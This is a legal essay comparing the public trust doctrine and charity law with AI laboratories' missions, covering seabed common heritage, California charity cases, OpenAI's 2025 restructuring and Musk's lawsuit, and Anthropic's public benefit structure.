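In *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024), the American law professor Christopher Mirasola starts from the failures of common heritage. He finds that after decades of debate, states agree on little beyond peaceful use, some benefit to humanity and a ban on sovereignty claims. They still disagree about whether mining must favour poorer countries and whether an international body must run it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the phrase "common heritage" to the moon, but no spacefaring nation had joined it when he wrote.

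Mirasola suggests that states stop arguing about what the phrase means and design a trust for each resource. They would have to decide what the trust property is, who benefits, who protects it and how, and what the beneficiary can do if the trustee fails. The answers could differ between the seabed and an asteroid. Mirasola uses space mining as his test case, and Hope Babcock had already proposed the public trust doctrine as a model for it.

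These are good questions, and the last points to the main gap in the seabed regime. But the framework leaves states to choose the trustee, decide who may sue, and decide whether the trust can end. States that create a trust by treaty can usually end it by treaty. Mirasola supports the comparison partly by tracing both doctrines to Roman law, which is weak support for a ban on sale. His better argument is that Hawaii and California have managed water with some success under the public trust doctrine, though both have courts that can summon the trustee.

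### Who appointed the trustee?

Beneficiaries rarely choose their trustee, which weakens the objection that nobody asked humanity before naming the Authority as its agent. Ruth appointed Daniel, and Mina had no say. But Ruth owned the money, whereas the states that set up the Authority did not own the seabed and had just agreed that nobody could.

The Authority's members did not need to own the seabed to make promises about it. France can bind itself not to mine without the Authority's permission, whoever owns the nodules. That does not explain why the United States, which is not a member, should need permission. Benvenisti, Criddle and Fox-Decent would reply that power over other people's interests creates duties even when nobody has appointed the person who holds it. Similarly, in ordinary law, someone who takes charge of trust property without authority can owe the duties of a trustee.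 This justifies telling the United States to take care of the seabed, but it does not show that the Authority has the right to decide who mines there.

### Courts and powerful states

No court can hear every claim on humanity's behalf. The Chamber's jurisdiction covers the seabed regime, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented. The duty of non-recognition partly makes up for this. Suppose an American company sells nodules to a smelter in a member state. That state must not recognise the company's title, so the smelter risks buying something it cannot prove it owns, and its bank may refuse to lend. This deterrent depends on national judges and officials enforcing the duty, and it disappears if the smelter is in the United States. The advisory opinion that the Assembly postponed would have clarified how far members' duty goes.

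Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, offers a different answer to states that stay outside the Convention. He separates its rules on who may have the minerals from its rules on pollution. Even if the first bind only members, he argues, customary law obliges every state to prevent serious harm, take proper care and assess the environmental effects before mining starts. The sediment that mining stirs up will drift beyond the licensed area. He thinks staying outside the Authority concentrates responsibility on the country that issued the licence, because no international regulator shares it.

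His argument resembles the old English rule that a buyer took the riverbed subject to the public's right of passage. The United States may be free to take the nodules, but it still owes other countries a duty not to pollute the water around them. That duty is probably the most secure part of the law for a state that never signed, but it doesn't prevent whoever collects the nodules from keeping them.

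The argument from custom is weaker for the metal itself. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration, and no state voted against it. But a vote for a principle does not show that a government accepted a particular body to manage the metal, and Congress passed the mining Act ten years later. The members have kept a place for the United States, electing Italy to a Council seat in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give the seat up if the United States joined. Field needed no such arrangement, because his ruling bound the Illinois Central whether or not the railroad agreed to it.

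## What already stops a private organisation from abandoning a public mission?

The United States could stay outside the seabed treaty because no court could make it join, but a state court can hold a charity's directors to the public purpose its founders chose when they set it up. Judges enforced charitable purposes for centuries before *Illinois Central*, and they still do so without relying on the public trust doctrine.

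### Property tied to a purpose

Suppose Ruth had left her $40,000 for the schooling of poor children in her town, without mentioning Mina. Daniel would hold the money in a charitable trust. No particular child could demand a share of it, so no child could sue him for misusing it or release him from his duty. The state's attorney general would enforce the trust instead. A charitable trust can also last forever, while the law has traditionally made private trusts end after a few generations.

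Most large charities are corporations, which own their property outright and have directors instead of a trustee. In California, they are still bound to their purpose much as a trust is. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal repeated an older rule that a purely charitable corporation holds everything it owns for the purposes in its articles of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The rule covers even gifts from donors who didn't specify a use.

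Directors still have more freedom with particular property than Field allowed the Illinois legislature with the harbour. A charity can sell its offices or its shares, but only if the proceeds go to the same purpose, much as Pennsylvania could sell gas and keep the royalties in trust.

### A college and a hospital

The leading California case arose at the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, which had trained osteopaths in Los Angeles since 1914. Osteopathy puts special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton and on treatment by hand. In 1961 most of the trustees decided to turn the college into a conventional medical school. They removed "osteopathic" from its name and applied for approval from the American Medical Association. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23.

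The state's attorney general sided with the majority. He had reviewed the changes and concluded they would not harm the public interest. He also argued that only he could bring such a case.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California held that serving the public interest was not enough, contrary to the attorney general's view, because donors had given their money for osteopathy. "The trust is not fulfilled merely by applying the assets in the public interest," he wrote. He also held that a minority of trustees may sue the majority. An attorney general has many other duties and may never hear about a breach, while trustees see the decisions being made. Because trustees are few, letting them sue would not expose charities to many hostile lawsuits.

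Justice McComb dissented, writing that the legislature had told the attorney general to correct such breaches and had given no similar right to outvoted trustees. His argument has some merit because boards are supposed to settle their disagreements by voting, but a vote cannot protect a purpose that most of the board wants to abandon.

*Holt* is a firmer guide to the principle than to the facts, because the trial judge had dismissed the case at the start and the Supreme Court of California had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. The majority trustees said that the two kinds of medicine hardly differed, and Traynor left that question for a trial. The minority won the right to sue, but the college never went back to training osteopaths and later became the medical school of the University of California, Irvine.

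Thirteen years later, the Queen of Angels case tested the same principle on a more sympathetic board. Franciscan sisters had run the Los Angeles hospital since 1927. By the end of the 1960s it was in financial trouble, and in 1971 its board leased the building to a commercial operator for 25 years, with options for another 20. The rent was at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The board planned to use much of it to open free clinics in poor parts of the city.

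The California Court of Appeal accepted that the clinics might be as worthy as the hospital, but held that this did not matter. The board pointed out that its articles also mentioned "acts of Christian charity", which would include running a free clinic. But the judges thought that a hospital was essential to all the other purposes. "Hospital" was in the corporation's name, the board had asked the public for donations to a hospital, and it had told the tax authorities that running one was its business. The board could keep the assets only if it kept the hospital open. If it closed the hospital, the assets would go to whoever was next in line under the articles.

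The judges also struck down a pension agreement. The sisters' religious order had claimed $16 million for their past work, although both sides had treated that work as donated. The board settled by promising $200 a month to every member over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital, for a total of $309,600 a year for 129 sisters. The trial judge had found that the order made the claim in good faith, but the money was still going to something other than the hospital.

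In these cases, courts were much stricter about a board changing its corporation's purpose than the Illinois courts were about lakebed grants that the legislature had approved. The rule was also easy to apply, because a judge can tell whether a corporation is running a hospital. Founders can give their successors more discretion by writing a broader purpose at the start, but the broader it is, the less a later court has to enforce.

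If a charity abandons its purpose altogether, a court can give its property to someone else to manage. In 1953, the Supreme Court of California considered the case of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, which had repudiated its charitable trust, and a local historical society replaced it as trustee. Attorneys general can also pursue property that has already left the charity, as in *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a Supreme Court of California case over land that a nonprofit had distributed among its members when it dissolved.

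### When the purpose fails

A permanent purpose will sometimes outlive its usefulness. The board can then ask a court to apply *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), which lets a judge redirect the property to a closely related purpose if the original has become impossible or impracticable.

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to persuade the public to end slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment ended it in 1865, and his relatives claimed that the gift had failed. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court of Massachusetts directed the money to helping formerly enslaved people. Horace Gray wrote the opinion, and 25 years later he joined Shiras's dissent in *Illinois Central*.

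A better purpose has usually not been enough to persuade judges to apply *cy pres*. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million for charitable work in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Within a few years the shares were worth more than $250 million. The foundation that managed the gift asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it would have done more good. A California judge refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin.

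*Cy pres* gives a charity a legitimate way to change a purpose that no longer works, but the board must first persuade a judge and usually answer to the attorney general as well. A board that thought its mission had become impossible could not validly decide that by itself and then spend the money as it liked. The public trust doctrine has no comparable settled procedure.

### Dartmouth College

Charities sometimes need protection from the state as well as from their own boards. Dartmouth College's 1769 royal charter put it under twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature renamed it a university, raised the number of trustees to 21, and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. It also created a board of overseers that could veto the trustees' decisions. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had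 sided with the state, to recover the college's records and seal.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract and that the Contract Clause stopped the legislature from rewriting it. New Hampshire had argued that the college was a public institution because education is a public concern. Marshall answered that a private gift does not become state property because it is given for a public purpose. The donors had relied on the charter's terms, and since most of them were dead, the corporation defended those terms on their behalf.

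The result looks like the opposite of *Illinois Central*, where a later legislature was free to undo what an earlier one had granted. Field could have distinguished the two cases, because the trustees of a college govern only the college, while the owner of the lakebed would have controlled a port. The college decision also restricted legislatures less than it first appeared to, because Justice Joseph Story suggested in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when it granted one, and most states went on to do so.

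In Dartmouth College v. Woodward, Chief Justice Marshall used the Contract Clause to protect the college's purposes from the state legislature. His reading of the clause would not have stopped the trustees themselves from abandoning those purposes. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have had to rely on charity law.

### Land promised to the public

Landowners can also tie property to a public use without setting up a charity. Under the rule of public dedication, an owner offers land to the public, usually by marking a street or square on a map and selling the lots around it. The public accepts through an official act or by using the land, and after that the owner cannot take it back. People who bought lots because of the map can often hold the owner to it as well, since the square was part of what they paid for.

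The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a dedication of this kind in *City of Cincinnati v. White* (1832). The founders of Cincinnati had drawn a plan in 1789 that left a strip beside the Ohio River as a common. No city yet existed to receive a deed, but the Court held that the dedication was valid without one. Once the public had used the common and people had acquired property in reliance on it, the original owners could not revoke the dedication.

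The most famous example is in Chicago. In 1836 the commissioners in charge of building a canal published a map that labelled part of the lakefront as a common "to remain forever open, clear and free of any buildings". The federal map of 1839 carried a similar promise about the strip to the north. Buyers of the lots across Michigan Avenue could see both promises when they paid.

Montgomery Ward ran his mail-order company from one of those lots. He first sued in 1890 to clear the park of structures and keep new ones out, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for him in 1897. By then the park was growing eastward as the city filled in the lake. In *Bliss v. Ward* (1902), the court held that the promise also covered the new ground, which had been under water when the maps were drawn.

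Ward's next suit, his least popular, was over a natural history museum. The department-store owner Marshall Field had left $8 million for it, and the park commissioners wanted to put it in the middle of the park. Ward stopped them in 1909. The commissioners then tried to condemn the neighbours' rights, but the court refused to allow it. The museum was eventually built just south of the park.

Kearney and Merrill argue that these suits protected the lakefront better than the public trust doctrine did. While Ward was winning, Illinois judges were approving landfill under that doctrine almost whenever the legislature agreed. Dedication had two practical advantages. The maps used plain words, so a judge only had to decide whether something was a building. And the people with the right to sue had a financial reason to do so, because an open park made their lots more valuable. Ward did not have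 to wait for an attorney general or prove that he spoke for the whole public.

His success also meant that one determined owner had blocked a museum that many people in Chicago wanted. The neighbouring owners could also let in a building they liked, and the Art Institute stands in the park partly because they agreed to it. A right that depends on neighbours' self-interest protects the public only while that interest matches the public's, as it did in Grant Park for a long time.

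Dedication is a rule about land, so it doesn't cover an AI laboratory's public promises. But Ward's suits show that a promise is much easier to enforce when someone nearby loses money if it is broken. OpenAI has donors and employees who may have relied on its promises, but few of them have a stake as definite as a lot on Michigan Avenue.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit. In 2018 it published a Charter explaining how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first.

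A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty, and an organisation does not create one by putting the phrase on its website. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares OpenAI to a man who lectures his friends for years about how eating meat harms humanity and then orders a steak. His friends may think less of him, but they can't sue. It would be different if he had collected $500 from them to buy vegetables. OpenAI did take donations, and its founding certificate, filed with the state of Delaware, committed them to a purpose. In court, OpenAI's Charter is mainly useful as evidence of what that purpose means.

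The same is true of what a charity tells the tax authorities, as the board of Queen of Angels discovered. Claims Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omitted the word "safely". The omission does not amend OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, but a future judge could ask why OpenAI made it.

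OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn only a limited return. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have held shares in an independent company and spent its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health, education and science.

OpenAI's plan was close to what the Queen of Angels board had tried. Both boards wanted to hand over the main enterprise in return for income to spend on other good works. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's plan. It argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach the duty owed to the public and would also be *ultra vires*, or beyond the board's legal powers. The second claim is stronger because an act beyond the board's powers can have no legal effect, as well as being wrong.

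OpenAI had a better answer than the hospital did, because its stated purpose is much wider. "Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" does not mention running a laboratory, and under the Charter, OpenAI might fulfil its mission by helping others. But OpenAI also wrote there that it had to be at the leading edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A judge using the method in *Queen of Angels* could take that sentence, together with OpenAI's years of building AI systems, as good evidence that control of the laboratory was essential to the mission.

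It was also unclear whether a court would have used that method. OpenAI is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, and courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that it was fully complying with its legal obligations, and deferred the dispute over which state's law applied. No judge had to decide, because in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

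### What Delaware and California required

OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also names a public purpose in its founding certificate. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the corporation and appoints its directors.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state had a say because its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, answers to the voters of a state with about a million people, but she can also go to court on behalf of the rest of humanity, who have no vote there.

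Jennings spent about a year on the review and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. In return for not objecting, she obtained several commitments:

- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, and will use the principles in the Charter to carry it out.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider what shareholders would earn.
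- A safety committee stays within the nonprofit and can stop the release of an AI system, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must be people who are not also directors of the company.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the state's terms and is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone. It also requires the company to publish an annual report on its mission and to supply the nonprofit with staff and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

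The second clause matters most for whether the board can give up the mission. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, for "so long as" it holds them. In the same clause, the California Attorney General accepted that the nonprofit's board will decide whether to give them up. Jennings's announcement does not include this qualification.

California left the board with the power to give up control, although the board may have a duty not to. The California Attorney General wrote into the agreement that the directors owe duties to the mission and to the public. A board that simply handed its shares to an investor would almost certainly breach those duties, and the state could sue. The case would be harder if the board gave up control for a very large sum and sincerely argued that humanity would benefit from the money.

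The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in the rights attached to the Class N shares. The notice does not count until it includes all the important facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement does not require the state's consent. If the attorney general objected, he would still have to persuade a court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about one of the most valuable companies in the world.

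*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports critics' complaint that the settlement had many gaps. Weissman, an advocate quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), questioned the nonprofit's will more than its legal powers. He called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The rule about separate directors addresses this only modestly, since colleagues who sit on both boards can outvote the two independent directors. But even if outvoted, those two could still be useful, because after *Holt* they could sue in California.

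In a comparison published that November, Not For Private Gain credited the final deal with keeping the attorneys general involved and preserving the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. It counted as a loss that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI itself once OpenAI had built it. If that is right, the attorneys general accepted a smaller role for the charity in the event it was founded for. They had reasons to compromise, since OpenAI said it needed to raise enormous sums and a lawsuit might have ended worse than a negotiated deal.

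### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce the mission himself. He sued in federal court in August 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland in the spring of 2026. His main claim was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a business. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send the gains, which his expert witness put at $134 billion, back to charity.

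Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. Musk was an awkward advocate for humanity because he owned a competitor, xAI. The defendants said he had once wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself and left when the other founders refused him control. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), they also denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

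Musk's case against OpenAI ended on 18 May without a decision on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring a charitable trust claim, so any claim he could have brought before August 2021 was too late. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the cap on profits. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI that he had sued too late, so they did not answer the remaining questions on the verdict form.

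The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports her view that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has not ruled. Appeal judges rarely disturb findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the alleged breach.

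The verdict means that Musk waited too long to sue. It doesn't mean that OpenAI kept to its mission, just as rejecting a late claim for a debt doesn't show that the debtor paid. OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict substantive, but that is true only of its finding about Musk's delay.

Musk would have faced other difficulties even if he had sued in time. The jurors would have had to decide whether his early conversations with Altman and Brockman had created a trust. Under the California cases, an attorney general could avoid that question by relying on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI (2026) also maintained in a pretrial filing that the court had already denied Musk standing to seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf. *Holt* helps trustees who are still on the board, but Musk had left in 2018.

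The state also has more time to sue. Delay generally does not defeat a public trust claim to a harbour, and California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charity claim. The two attorneys general were therefore much better placed than Musk to test whether OpenAI had broken its trust, but they chose to negotiate.

### A company that was never a charity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a similar mission, but it has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021 and never held its business as charitable property. Its directors must balance its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and a majority of the voting shares can change the purpose.

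Anthropic has added its own protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement without the trustees' consent. If they did, no attorney general could object that Anthropic was diverting charitable assets, because it has none.

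## Does the doctrine support a mission that no board or official can give away?

Charity law only partly protects a mission. The public trust doctrine might set a firmer limit, because judges have used it to cancel sales that a legislature had approved.

Someone who wanted to apply the doctrine to a company's mission could argue as follows:

1. The organisation owes its mission to humanity.
2. The people who run the organisation hold their power over it for humanity and not for themselves.
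3. People who hold power for others cannot release themselves from the duty that comes with it.
4. No official speaks for all of humanity, so no official can release them either.
5. An attempt to surrender the mission is therefore invalid.

No court or scholar appears to have made this argument. It combines ideas from trust law, charity law and *Illinois Central* that do not fit together neatly.

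### The nearest attempts

Hawaii has one of the broadest public trust doctrines in the country, and in 2025 a lawyer there, Tamlyn Hunt, tried to use it against OpenAI. Hunt wanted a court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safety measures. In a brief summarised in MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts had "already established the exact legal framework" for the case, citing the *Navahine* climate settlement.

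In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the whole complaint. Hunt feared harm to jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language, but had not shown any personal injury that other residents would not share. An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to offer similar systems. The judge let Hunt rewrite and refile the other four claims but not the public trust claim, reasoning that the doctrine concerns the duties of the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. Hunt replied that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but none of them was a defendant.

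Hunt filed an amended complaint the next month and asked for a restraining order. Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that the judge told OpenAI to respond. Hunt could not bring back the public trust claim in the amended complaint.

Hunt's complaint was about dangerous products, not a board that had given up its mission, so the ruling does not decide the argument above. But the judge's reasoning would defeat that argument too. The reasoning is one paragraph long, and Hawaii's supreme court could read the state constitution differently. Still, California judges reached a similar result when they told the group suing over bird deaths to sue the counties instead of the wind turbine owners.

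Scholars who want to extend the doctrine have mostly kept the state as trustee, as Mirasola does for the seabed and outer space. *Extending the Public Trust Doctrine*, which proposes protecting culturally significant works of art, comes a little closer to supporting a mission that no one can give away, because it describes the doctrine as placing limits and duties on owners. But it still applies the doctrine to objects that someone can sell or damage, and a mission isn't that kind of object.

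One commentator, James Myers, calls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a trustee for humanity. Myers uses the language of ordinary trusts and does not mention the public trust doctrine. He treats AGI as the trust property, which is awkward because OpenAI had not built AGI when he wrote, and nobody can hold in trust something that does not exist yet.

### Whose mission is it?

People who say an AI laboratory owes its mission to humanity usually rely on its founders' promises. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman saying in a 2017 interview, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." But wanting to be accountable to people does not give them a way to demand answers. Myers complains that the public does not choose OpenAI's board and has no way to question it.

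The founding documents are better evidence. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes a clause that barred the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit from ever benefiting a director or any other private person. Under a clause like that, the directors can fairly be said to hold the organisation's assets for others. Even so, in a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI disputed that it had broken what it called a "purported charitable trust".

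It is harder to show that the directors owe a duty to humanity itself, because a duty of loyalty normally arises from a relationship. In 2016 the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating companies such as Google and Facebook as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the users who give them personal data. Huq (2021), in *The Public Trust in Data*, objects that a company whose camera films a street has no relationship with the people walking past. Stretching the idea to cover them, he writes, would turn it into a "free-floating, miasmatic duty of trustworthiness". An AI laboratory has customers, but its mission also covers people who will never use its systems and people who are not yet born. Like the passers-by, most of humanity has no relationship with the company.

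Charity law avoids this difficulty by tying the assets to a purpose, so nobody has to show a relationship with each person the purpose might help. The claim that directors hold their power for others is therefore fairly strong for a charity with a clear founding certificate. It is weaker for Anthropic, whose directors must balance humanity's benefit against shareholders' interests. The claim may have no legal support for a company that has only put a mission on its website.

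### Who can release the board?

Mina can release Daniel from his duty once she is an adult. The leading English case on ending a trust this way is *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), which Wilde (2023) describes in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply*. A will left East India Company stock in trust for a child and required the trustees to save the income and hand everything over when he turned 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it, and the court let him have it because he was the only person entitled to it.

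Later judges went further. In 1860 a grandson inherited his grandfather's unpublished manuscripts and £1,000 towards printing them, so that sales of the books could help pay for college. Whether the books would make a profit was in some doubt, and the court let him take the £1,000 instead. Under the modern rule, beneficiaries can end or rewrite a trust, whatever its terms, if they all agree, are all adults of sound mind, and are together entitled to all of the property.

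Anyone who might have a claim in the future also has to agree. Suppose Ruth's will had left any money Mina did not spend to Mina's children. Mina could not end the trust by herself, even before she had children, because any children born later would have a claim.

A trust for humanity could never meet these conditions. Children and people not yet born cannot consent, and a single adult's refusal would keep the trust going. Under Britain's *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a judge can approve a change on behalf of someone unborn, but generally only if it would benefit that person. The judge cannot agree on behalf of a competent adult who objects.

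Lawyers usually explain the rule by saying that the beneficiaries are the real owners of the property. In *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, Wilde (2023) argues that ownership does not explain all the cases, and that a court may sometimes refuse a request to end a trust. If he is right, humanity might need a judge's approval to end a trust even if everyone agreed.

American courts are stricter than English ones about letting beneficiaries end a trust. Even if all the beneficiaries agree, they cannot end a trust that still has a "material purpose" to carry out. Jotwell, a journal that reviews new legal scholarship, traces this rule to *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 Massachusetts case.

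Charities raise the further question of whether an official could release the duty for everyone. In a 2018 English case, a lawyer suggested that the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries and mentioned the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, but the judges found it hard to see how the rule could apply. Wilde thinks an attorney general can sometimes make a charity's money available earlier than the donor wanted, but cannot use the rule to change what the money is for. Otherwise, he warns, a left-leaning attorney general could take money from "elitist" charities for social justice, and a right-leaning one could take it from "woke" charities to pay down the national debt.

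This supports the claim that no official can release a board from its duty, but for a different reason from the one in the argument, which was that no official speaks for all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general does, in a sense, speak for humanity when OpenAI is the charity, because she can sue on its behalf. But she cannot give humanity's interest away, just as Daniel cannot give away Mina's money even though he can sue to protect it.

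An attorney general can come close to releasing a charity from its mission by not suing. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of Delaware and California won 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed its restructuring. They did not release OpenAI from its mission, but they were the officials best placed to challenge the new structure, and they decided not to. A court, unlike an attorney general, can change a charity's purpose by *cy pres*. So it would be more accurate to say that neither a board nor an official can end the duty alone.

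Trustees can still leave the job. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 705. Resignation of trustee* lets a trustee resign with at least 30 days' notice or a court's approval, but the trustee stays liable for past mistakes. The North Carolina law firm Pierce Law explains that the trust continues under a successor, who receives the property and the records. Similarly, every director of a laboratory could resign without ending its mission if their replacements took on the same duty.

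### A duty that lasts and a sale that fails

A surrender may still take effect even if nobody can release a board from its duty. If Daniel sells Mina's bonds to an innocent buyer at full price, he still owes her his duty, but the buyer normally keeps the bonds.

The argument about humanity uses "surrender" in two senses. A board might surrender its duty by declaring that it no longer owes humanity anything, and the rules on release give good reason to think this declaration would have no effect. A board might also surrender control by selling the company. Those rules do not show that the sale would fail, so anyone who wants to undo it needs a separate rule limiting the board's power to sell.

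*Illinois Central* has that separate rule, so the argument needs the public trust doctrine and not just ordinary trust law. A court would then have to accept that a board is enough like the Illinois legislature for the same limit to apply.

### The harbour and the company

| | Chicago's harbour | A company's mission to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Illinois, a sovereign state | A private board that cannot make laws |
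| Property | A lakebed that was already public | Shares, computers, contracts and AI models that the organisation bought or built |
| Public | The people of Illinois | Everyone alive, and people not yet born |
| Limit on transfer | A rule that judges found in the state's own position, with two exceptions | Whatever the founding documents, contracts and charity law contain |
| Power to take it back | A later legislature repealed the grant | A later board has none, unless the contract or a court gives it one |
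| Enforcer | The state's attorney general | An attorney general for a charity, or large shareholders for a public benefit corporation |

One sentence in *Illinois Central* might apply to boards as well as states. The U.S. Supreme Court stated that nobody could make an irrepealable contract out of a conveyance "by a grantor in disregard of a public trust". This refers to any grantor, but "irrepealable" is a word about legislation. A legislature can repeal its own act, whereas a board that regrets a contract has to keep to it, buy its way out, or persuade a court that the contract was never valid.

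Kearney and Merrill list several questions that the case left open, including whether a state may transfer trust property to a nonprofit corporation. Lawyers have argued about whether a state may transfer part of the lake to an organisation like Loyola, not about whether such an organisation becomes a public trustee of property it already owns.

The most important difference is probably in the property. The lakebed belonged to the public before the railroad asked for it, so the Court was protecting something people already had. An AI company's models did not exist until its staff built them with investors' money. The public may come to depend on those models as it depended on the harbour, but dependence on a private product does not usually make the product public.

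The public has a better moral claim to AI models than to most products, because AI companies trained the models on text and images that millions of people produced. But this is weak as a claim about trust property, because the people who wrote the text usually each own the rights to their own work. The argument would also apply to every laboratory that trained on the same material, whatever its mission.

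A mission owed to humanity has a public that is in one respect easier to identify than a harbour's, because it includes everyone. But humanity has no legislature, so its protection depends on whichever state the laboratory happens to be incorporated in.

### Three ways to use the comparison

Nothing in the case law so far supports applying the public trust doctrine to a company's mission as law. A court that did so could treat the sale of a laboratory as void even if the founding documents allowed it, but it would first have to extend the doctrine from states to private companies and from physical resources to a purpose. Huffman notes that most courts have ignored even Sax's call to extend it to a wider range of natural resources. A state that owned an AI system and declared a trust over it would have a much easier case, since there would already be a public trustee and a definite piece of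 property.

A more modest claim is that the doctrine can guide judges applying charity law. They can already hold a board to its purpose, but charity law sometimes leaves them with a hard question, such as whether a board acting in good faith may trade control of a laboratory for an enormous sum. The lakefront cases suggest that the judge should ask who will make the important decisions after the sale, and should be wary of conditions that nobody is likely to enforce. The judge would still be applying charity law, and could decide that the sale was justified.

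The claim could also be purely moral. On this view, a board that has told the public it works for humanity wrongs the public by abandoning that mission in a sale, whether or not the sale is legally valid. Only this version could cover a laboratory with no charitable assets and no binding purpose. It would not undo any contract, but it could affect whom a laboratory can hire, and it gives founders a reason to write a binding limit into their governing documents while they still control them.

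The moral and legal claims need different evidence. Proving that selling a laboratory would be a betrayal does not prove that a judge can cancel the sale. Hunt's defeat in Hawaii is good evidence against applying the doctrine as law, but it has very little bearing on the moral claim.

### Objections

OpenAI wrote its own mission, whereas Illinois did not choose to have Lake Michigan. People can usually change goals they set for themselves, but they lose some of that freedom once others have acted on what they said. For example, the founders of Cincinnati could not take back the common beside the river after people had bought lots around it. This reasoning applies to OpenAI's donors, and perhaps to employees who turned down better-paid jobs. It does not apply to most of humanity, who gave OpenAI nothing and did not act on its promise.

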